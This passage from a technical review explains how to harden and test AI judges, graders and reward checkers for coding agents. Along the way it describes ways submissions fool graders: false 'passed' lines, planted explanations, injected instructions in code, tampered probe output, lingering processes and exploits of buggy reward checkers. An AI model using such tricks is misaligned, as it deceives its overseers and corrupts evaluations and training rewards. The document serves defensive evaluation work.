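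A correct acceptance still earns the full 1.00 without any evidence, because failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that a program works. A program can pass by misleading the judge into stopping its search, and even without such interference ARBITER failed to break more than a third of the faulty programs. A counterexample should therefore be able to overturn a pass from the hidden tests, but the lack of one shouldn't replace those tests.

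### Planted canary values

*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes FALCON, which looks for security flaws in submitted code. One language model writes scripts, called probes, that run the code with hostile inputs. The probes don't specify what should happen. FALCON then applies fixed rules to the trace of each run, and a second model judges only the traces the rules can't settle.

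Many probes plant a canary, a distinctive string that should appear only if something goes wrong. For example, a probe might put one in a file outside the folder the program is allowed to share. If the string turns up in the program's output, the program has leaked the file. The judge can then look for a specific event instead of deciding whether the code seems safe.

The judge sees the trace and the public task description but never the source code, so a reassuring comment in the code can't influence it. Le and colleagues compared ways of checking on 119 tasks, using test inputs with known correct verdicts:

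| Method | Accuracy | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 reads the source code | 61% | 28% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 reads the trace | 88% | 0.2% | 24% |
| Fixed rules read the trace | 97.5% | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| Fixed rules, then GPT-5.2 for unsettled traces | 98.6% | 0.2% | 2.7% |

The language model was much more accurate when it read traces, and it cost about half as much, but it still rejected almost a quarter of the secure cases. The fixed rules account for most of the full system's accuracy, and using them first cut the cost to about a fourteenth of having GPT-5.2 read the source. The comparison measures only how well each method interprets a run, because the benchmark supplied inputs chosen to expose the flaws.

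A repair experiment tested the whole system, including its search for such inputs. GPT-5.4-mini revised its code over five rounds using feedback from one of four methods. Hidden tests then measured whether the programs were both working and secure:

| Feedback | Rise in programs the method called secure | Rise in programs that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | 33.3 points | 25.2 points |
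| CodeQL, which analyses code without running it | 5.0 points | 6.7 points |
| Language model reading the source code | 16.0 points | None |
| Tests whose expected outputs a language model wrote | 11.8 points | Fell by 1.7 points |

The drop in the last row is two of the 119 tasks, so it could be chance. The source-code judge had the same problem as the judge in the video repair loop. It reported steady progress while the share of programs passing the hidden tests stayed the same.

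FALCON also reports "no-evidence" instead of "secure" when none of its probes gives usable evidence about a program. When Le and colleagues used FALCON to train models, however, they gave both results the full security reward to avoid punishing correct code. A program that made every probe fail to run properly would also have earned that reward.

The system rejects a probe that replaces the code it should test, or that prints the canary itself and reports a leak. These checks removed 11.4% of the probes in one set of experiments. They protect good programs from false accusations, but a hostile program could still mislead the judge. The probe loads the submitted code into its own process and prints the observations there, so the code could tamper with what the judge reads. The canaries also share a fixed prefix, which a program could detect.

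### Isolating the program

If the submission runs beside the grader, it may be able to reach the hidden answers, the grader's code or the judge's prompt. Zhou and colleagues built Breakwater to prevent this after their attacks had beaten the Harbor framework both with and without a judge. It adds five safeguards:

| Safeguard | Type of attack it addresses |
|---|---|
| Records a fingerprint of the environment's program files and fails the submission if they change | Replacing a standard tool or package with a dishonest one |
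| Sends the agent's requests to outside models through a filter | Getting help from a forbidden model |
| Stops every process when the agent's time ends | Leaving a hidden process that later changes the score |
| Keeps a log that the agent can neither read nor write | Deleting evidence of a violation |
| Runs the submitted code in a separate container with few privileges | Planting code that reads hidden answers or changes the judge's prompt |

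The external log records the agent's actions and whatever reasoning its software outputs. A judge that reads this log can trust that the recorded actions took place, which it couldn't do with Harbor's editable log. The reasoning still comes from the agent, so the judge should treat it as proof only of what the agent wrote.

Breakwater caught every listed attack, but Zhou and colleagues produced these attacks themselves and designed the defence in response to them. The result shows that Breakwater closes the gaps they found, but it is much weaker evidence that its five safeguards would stop attacks someone else designed to get around them.

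The planted explanations described in the previous section are harder to defend against. Breakwater caught both listed attacks of this kind, but none of its safeguards can determine whether an explanation is true. The external log can show, for example, that an agent opened an answer file before claiming to have written the same tests independently. But an explanation that fits the logged actions could still mislead the judge.

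An isolated grader can also reject honest work. If a task allows an agent to update a tool, the fingerprint will change even though the agent hasn't cheated. The builder has to decide beforehand which files the agent may change and keep those files out of the grader.

### Combining rules and judges

A builder might hope that a rule and a judge will catch each other's mistakes. Whether they do depends on how the system combines their verdicts. Fujiyama and Shamim tested a hybrid that confirmed a finding if either the rule or a majority of six judges did. The table compares it with its parts and with two of the judges alone:

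| Method | Genuine findings confirmed | Forgeries confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 100% | 97% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 97% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 61% | 0% |
| Majority of six judges | 55% | 6% |
| Rule or majority | 100% | 99% |

The hybrid did worse than either part because an attacker needed to fool only one of them. If forgeries fool the rule with probability a and the judges with probability b, then

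max(a, b) ≤ P(either is fooled) ≤ min(1, a + b),

P(both are fooled) ≤ min(a, b).

With a = 0.97 and b = 0.06, the forgery rate is at least 97% under an "or" and at most 6% under an "and". The original rule confirmed every genuine finding in this set, so requiring the rule and the judges to agree would confirm 55% of them, the same as the judges alone. Fujiyama and Shamim report that requiring agreement confirmed nothing on their data, apparently because they used the hardened rule, which had confirmed none of these findings.

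The majority vote rejected most forgeries but missed almost half of the genuine findings. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 alone did slightly better on both measures at about a sixth of the cost. The forgeries came from a fixed collection, so the 6% may underestimate how often an attacker who adapts would succeed.

A panel's verdict also depends on which judges are on it. Changing the panel's members altered the verdict on 6 of 34 cases, although asking the same judge again changed only 1.8% of its verdicts. A developer could therefore repeat a panel's vote, get nearly the same verdicts each time, and still not know how much they depend on the choice of judges. Fujiyama and Shamim recommend listing the exact members of a panel whenever its results are published.

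### Grading the submission that prints "10 passed"

In the running example, the submission should pass only if it passes all ten hidden tests and doesn't cheat. The builder can treat these as two separate requirements, each judged on different evidence.

The harness starts the submission in its own restricted container and sends it one test input at a time. A comparison program outside the container holds the correct answers and checks each returned value. It finds eight matches and two mismatches. The submission still prints "10 passed", but neither the printed text nor the exit code affects the verdict.

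The comparison program also saves the two failing inputs with their expected and returned values. Anyone who doubts the result can rerun those inputs in a fresh container.

Counting matches doesn't require a language model. The model is more useful for the second requirement, where it reads the source code for signs of cheating, such as the stored answers in the previous section. If it finds any, it must propose new inputs for the comparison program to try. Checking the outputs for these inputs requires a reference solution or some other way to find the correct answers.

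The harness then combines the results with an "and":

| Hidden tests | Review of the code | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| At least one wrong value | Any result | Fail |
| Ten correct values | New input makes the program fail | Fail |
| Ten correct values | Judge suspects cheating but can't demonstrate it | Escalate |
| Ten correct values | Judge finds no problem | Pass |
| Harness couldn't complete a test | Any result | Repeat the test, then escalate |

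The harness should put a submission in the last row only if the harness's own equipment failed. A crash by the submission counts as a wrong value, because otherwise a submission that was certain to fail could crash and go to a tired reviewer instead.

With these rules, the example fails regardless of what it prints or how persuasive its comments are. A correct program whose specification requires an alarming error message still passes the tests, because the comparison program never reads the message. An instruction injected into the source code could still make the judge overlook stored answers, but only if the program has already returned ten correct values. The hidden tests are the remaining protection against such a program, so they should use fresh inputs for each run to make stored answers less likely to match.

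## Testing a judge before relying on it

The harness described above counts test results without a language model, but it still relies on one to look for cheating in the source code. Many judges decide far more than that. To measure how easily false tool output sways a judge, a builder can give it work with a known outcome, alter only the tool output, and count the verdicts that change.

### Choosing the items

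The test set needs both good and bad work, because a false "10 passed" can cause an error only on a program that fails, and a false crash report only on one that works. Most of the failures should be near-misses, such as programs that pass nine of the ten hidden tests. If the failures are obvious, the log-odds account predicts that false text will change few verdicts, which would make the judge look more robust than it is.

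Disagreement between models can help find near-misses. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, challenged the verdicts of nine models on 14 judging tasks. The best low-compute predictor of which verdicts would change was how evenly a panel of models had split on the item beforehand.

The correct verdicts must come from a source that neither the judge nor the altered output can influence, such as hidden tests run in isolation or people who haven't seen the tool output. Some items have no clear answer. When labelling the generated videos, Xu dropped four of the 40 prompts because the events they described, such as lighting a candle, were too hard to make out at the judge's resolution. Dropping unclear items makes the labels more reliable but the test easier than real use, so a builder who does this should record how many they dropped.

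### Changing only the tool output

The judge should first assess every item at least twice with the original evidence, because its verdict may change between runs. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare 50 pairs of answers ten times each, with its randomness setting at zero. Two runs on the same pair disagreed 6.4% of the time on average, and all the disagreement came from ten of the 50 pairs. If false tool output seemed to change 6% of that judge's verdicts, this noise alone could explain the change.

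For the running example, a full test would include these versions:

| What changes | Items | What a good judge does |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a repeat run) | All | Gives the same verdict |
| A neutral line joins the log | All | Gives the same verdict |
| A false success line joins the log | Failed programs | Still rejects |
| A false failure line joins the log | Good programs | Still accepts |
| A broken version replaces the program and its output | Good programs | Changes to a rejection |

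The last row detects a judge that never changes its verdict. *MAWILE* (2026), a toolkit for auditing judges, likewise reports separate rates for repeat runs, for changes that preserve the meaning, and for changes that should alter the judgment.

The neutral line should be as long as the false ones. Otherwise the builder can't tell whether a verdict changed because of the line's claim or because the log had an extra line.

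When testing a judge, adding a false line to the tool output is safer than replacing a true one. If the runner's summary is the only record of the two failures and the false line replaces it, even a perfect judge can't reach the right verdict unless it can run the tests itself. Replacing the summary shows how vulnerable the whole system is, but not whether the judge weighs evidence well.

Testing a judge against false claims of both success and failure matters because it can be weaker against one of them. In the experiment with the false expert's note, Brown and colleagues found that on four of the five datasets, a note claiming failure overturned a larger share of correct verdicts than one claiming success. The reverse was true on SWE-bench Verified. Testing only false claims of success would have missed the larger effect on most of these datasets.

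The test should also change one thing at a time. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) gave agents a false finding after the agents had answered a question about a medical image. Claude Opus 5 abandoned a correct answer in one of 13 cases when the finding came from a tool, and in ten of 13 when it was a sentence attributed to a radiologist. But the two versions differed in format and position as well as source, so the study can't show which difference mattered. Roy and colleagues suggest adding two conditions that would help, one in which a machine's finding is pasted in as text and one in which a tool returns a radiologist's finding.

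### A worked example

Suppose the test set contains 200 failed programs. With the original logs, the judge correctly rejects 180 and accepts the other 20. With a false success line added to each log, it accepts 27 of the 180 it had rejected.

The flip rate is therefore

27 / 180 = 15%.

A different sample of programs would have given a slightly different figure. The usual 95% margin of error for a proportion p measured on n items is

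1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85/180) ≈ 0.052,

so the true flip rate is probably between about 10% and 20%.

The false-accept rate is the share of all 200 failed programs that the judge accepts. It starts at 20/200, or 10%. If the judge still accepts the original 20, the rate rises to 47/200, or 23.5%, an increase of 13.5 percentage points.

Some of the 27 flips may be noise. The 180 programs are those the judge happened to get right the first time, and it would get a few of them wrong on a second try even with the original log. If a repeat run with that log changes four of the 180 verdicts, noise accounts for about 2 percentage points of the 15% flip rate, and the false line accounts for roughly 13.

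The exact McNemar test checks whether the remaining difference could be chance. It uses only the items whose verdict changed, and gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if changes in either direction were equally likely. With 27 changes towards acceptance and none towards rejection, that probability is 2 × (1/2)²⁷, or about one in 67 million. Small tests are much less conclusive. Five changes in one direction and none in the other give a probability of 6%, and six give 3%. Roy and colleagues found six changes to none for one model, but the result no longer met the usual 5% threshold after they corrected for testing four models.

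In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026; not the team that built SINGULARITY-BENCH) used nearly the same procedure to test judges that label a chatbot's reply as safe or unsafe. They added fixed sentences around each reply and checked by program that the reply itself hadn't changed. When they put a short refusal in front of harmful replies, GPT-4o-mini changed 58 of its 291 correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", a flip rate of 19.9% (interval 15% to 24%). Its verdicts on the original replies changed between repeat runs only 0.5% of the time. Taking the majority of three verdicts lowered the flip rate only to 18.2%. The test was uninformative for DeepSeek's chat model, whose verdicts on the original replies changed between repeat runs 4.8% of the time, more than any of its flip rates.

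A result of zero flips also needs a margin of error. If the true flip rate is p, the chance of seeing no flips in 100 independent trials is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03.

A judge that never flips its verdict in 100 trials could still have a true flip rate of about 3%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after n trials without a flip is 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 trials. Each trial needs a different item, because repeating 30 items ten times would mostly measure the same 30 verdicts again.

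### What each measure hides

A flip rate covers only the items that a judge initially got right, so it doesn't show how often the judge was wrong to begin with. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) reports that adding harmless-looking text around harmful replies flipped 100% of one small model's correct verdicts and 57% of another's. But the first model had recognised only 16 harmful replies and the second 175, so the two rates describe different items. A fairer comparison would use only the items that both judges initially got right, as Zhao and Yang did with their 56 shared robot clips.

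The flip rate also leaves out wrong verdicts that become right. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a flip rate of zero when a disclaimer was put before harmful replies, even though the disclaimer led it to change ten mistaken "safe" verdicts to "unsafe".

*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) instead divides the number of changed verdicts by the total number of items, whether or not the first verdict was right, so its flip rate measures stability rather than correctness. By that definition, the worked example has a flip rate of 27/200, or 13.5%.

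The change in the false-accept rate includes the judge's initial mistakes, but changes in opposite directions can cancel out. If the false line had also led the judge to reject five of the 20 programs it first accepted, the false-accept rate would have risen only to 21%, with the same 27 new errors. Relative increases, such as the "up to 90%" in the abstract of *Gaming the Judge*, are also confusing, so it is best to report the rates before and after.

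Both measures describe one particular alteration. Fujiyama and Shamim compared rules with judges using the false-confirmation curve F(α), which shows how the error rate grows as the attacker controls more of the evidence. They summarise the curve by the breakpoint defined earlier and by its area, which is its average height over the budgets tested.

Breakpoint and area are both needed because they can rank judges differently. Gemma 2 9B looks much weaker than Llama 3.1 8B by breakpoint, but Llama's area was larger (0.37 against 0.29) because forgeries eventually fooled it far more often. The left end of the curve is most relevant to a builder who expects attackers to control only a line or two, and the right end to one whose judge reads logs written almost entirely by the submission. The builder also has to convert α into characters, since it is a fraction of the original length and 10% could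 be a phrase in a short reply or several pages in a build log.

### Errors that spoil the test

An altered output can't mislead a judge that never sees it. In the study by Roy and colleagues, an agent received the tool's false finding only if it chose to call the tool. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 15 questions correctly from the image alone, then gave up three of those answers, an error rate of 20.0%. But it called the tool in only eight of the 15 cases. The other seven counted as resistance, although the agent never saw the false finding. Without them, the rate is three out of eight, or 37.5%.

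The 20.0% figure estimates how often the whole system goes wrong, including cases where the agent doesn't consult the tool. The 37.5% figure estimates how often a false finding misleads an agent that has read it, though the agent may have called the tool mainly when it was unsure and so easier to mislead. The same error can occur with a judge that receives a finished log if the harness trims the log and removes the false line. The builder should therefore search the final prompt for the altered text before counting an item.

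Forged text added to a prompt can push out genuine evidence, and that loss could itself change the judge's verdict. Fujiyama and Shamim checked for this by shortening the evidence without adding anything. The verdict didn't change in any of 161 cases, so their forgeries had succeeded because of the text they added.

A test can be unreliable if its labels come from the mechanism being tested. The original text-matching rule in Fujiyama and Shamim's pipeline got its perfect score this way. In a pilot, the researchers had a language model read 50 findings without seeing the pipeline's conclusions. On the 44 findings the model could decide, the original rule agreed with it 73% of the time, while the two rules that were hardest to forge agreed only 34% and 23% of the time. The pilot suggests that the perfect score was misleading, though the researchers don't treat the model's answers as the truth,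 and two human experts have yet to label the findings.

A second source of labels doesn't help if the comparison contains no difficult cases. Roy and colleagues used a language model and a text search to check whether agents had mentioned a conflict with the false finding. In one condition, the two methods agreed on all 25 errors, but only because the label was "no" every time for both, so Cohen's kappa was zero. The methods agreed on 265 of the 293 explanations overall (90%), but kappa was only 0.42 because the search missed 27 of the conflicts that the model reported.

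A test with a fixed list of attacks gives only a lower bound on how often an attacker could succeed, as the search that fooled DeepSeek-Coder-V2 showed. The shortest forgery such a search finds is only an upper bound on the length an attacker needs, because a better search might find a shorter one. A builder who adjusts the judge's prompt after seeing which attacks worked should keep some attacks back for a final test, because the judge may have improved only on the attacks the builder saw.

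The choice of judges for a panel is another source of error. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea of Cohen's kappa to more than two judges. Fujiyama and Shamim calculated it for different panels of three judges on the same 39 findings, and it ranged from 0.545 to 0.883 depending only on the panel. A reader would probably call the lowest-scoring panel moderately consistent and the highest-scoring panel highly consistent.

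### Why accuracy doesn't predict robustness

A test on honest records can't show whether a judge relies on the log or the work, because the two usually agree. Suppose the last line of the log is correct for 95% of programs. A judge that reads only that line will be right 95% of the time, and so will one that ignores it and checks the work with 95% accuracy. If someone makes every last line false, the first judge will get every verdict wrong, while the second will still be right 95% of the time.

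Judges that read all the evidence can differ too. In the log-odds account, a judge's accuracy depends only on whether its log-odds are above or below zero, while its robustness also depends on how far they are from zero.

In *Gaming the Judge*, GLM-4.1V and Claude Sonnet 4 had F1 scores within 0.002 of each other on the original records, but the rewritten reasoning raised GLM's false accepts far more than Sonnet's. Despite the similar F1 scores, their errors on the original records also differed. GLM recognised more of the real successes but passed 31% of failures, compared with 16% for Sonnet.

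Consistency on repeat runs is no better a guide. In *Jagged Judges*, Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent of the nine models when researchers repeated a question or made trivial changes to it, altering only 2% of its verdicts. When a user kept disagreeing with it, it changed 44%, the fourth-highest rate. Changes made under this pressure were far more often from right to wrong than the reverse. The study deliberately chose items on which judges were likely to be uncertain, and the pressure came through conversation, so these rates don't carry over to false tool output, but they show that a judge can be highly consistent on repeat runs and still change many of its verdicts when challenged.

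### When to test again

A judge's test result applies only to the combination of model, prompt, harness and type of work that was tested. Zhou and colleagues kept the model the same and changed only the grading prompt, telling the judge to ignore tone and framing and grade only the harmful content. GPT-4o-mini's flip rate fell from 19.9% to 1.7%. A prompt edit made for an unrelated reason could just as easily make a judge weaker.

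The answer format can affect how often a judge changes its answer. On one set of safety questions in *Jagged Judges*, a counterargument changed 18% of yes-or-no verdicts but 3% of scores on a five-point scale. A false claim that three other reviewers disagreed changed 29% of the verdicts and 40% of the scores. The comparison isn't exact, because a score generally had to move by at least two points to count as a change.

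A builder should repeat the test after changing the judge's model, prompt, scoring scale or panel members, and when the judge starts to grade a new kind of work. The same applies after changes to the harness, particularly to how it trims or labels tool output. If a hosted model can change without notice, running a small fixed set of items every week would help detect changes. A judge that supplies training rewards also needs testing during training, since the model being trained may find weaknesses that earlier tests did not cover.

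Cost is rarely a good reason to skip testing. Zhou and colleagues spent less than $10 on model calls for their whole experiment, which covered 600 replies and eight judges, though a judge that runs its own tools would cost more. Software can also generate some of the tests. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) describe an open-source library from RAND, a research organisation, that builds test sets for a given judge and benchmark. They tried it on four judges and four benchmarks, and no judge was reliable on every benchmark. Formatting changes alone affected some results.

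### Fuzzing a checker before training

Developers often train models with rewards from a fixed program, such as one that compares a mathematical answer with the correct one, instead of a language model. If the program accepts some wrong answers, training can teach the model to produce them. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) looks for these faults before training by fuzzing the program, which means running it on many generated inputs to find the ones it handles wrongly.

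The procedure starts with tasks whose answers are known. A program generates altered answers, such as one that gives two contradictory results or one that prints the expected text without computing it, and records whether each is correct. The checker under test and a stricter reference version then grade every answer. An answer that only the checker under test accepts points to a possible fault.

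Ray tried this on checkers with deliberate bugs, which accepted 83% of the wrong maths answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs. Those rates say nothing about how common such bugs are, but repairing the checkers step by step showed which fixes mattered. For programs, the results on 100 wrong submissions were:

| What the checker accepts | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|
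| Expected text in the printed output, or a pass on the visible tests | 55 |
| Correct return values on the visible tests | 26 |
| Correct return values on visible and hidden tests | 0 |

Ray also tested Math-Verify, an open-source checker, which accepted all 40 correct maths answers and 10 of the 60 wrong ones. Those 10 contained the right number but did not give it as a final answer in the format Ray required, so a developer with looser requirements might not count them as wrong. A checker built on SymPy, a mathematics library, accepted all 40 correct answers and none of the wrong ones.

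A third tool, which checks the structure of tool calls, accepted none of 80 faulty calls, but it had failed to parse any of them and so never checked for the faults. Counting these rejections as detected faults is the same mistake as counting a judge that never saw the false line as having resisted it. A builder should record how many inputs the checker could parse as well as how many it rejected.

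The buggy checkers were easy to exploit. A search using only the reward as feedback found an accepted wrong maths answer within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials. In another experiment, a program repeatedly kept and modified the highest-reward answers. Its answers averaged a reward of 0.97 from the buggy maths checker, but the strict checker accepted only 15% of them. The search chose from a fixed set of answer templates that included known exploits, so a real model might take longer to find one.

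The strict checkers accepted no wrong answers in these tests, but Ray notes that this holds only for the generated cases. If both checkers have the same fault, they will agree on the wrong answer and the comparison won't reveal it. Someone should also read a sample of the answers that both checkers accept.
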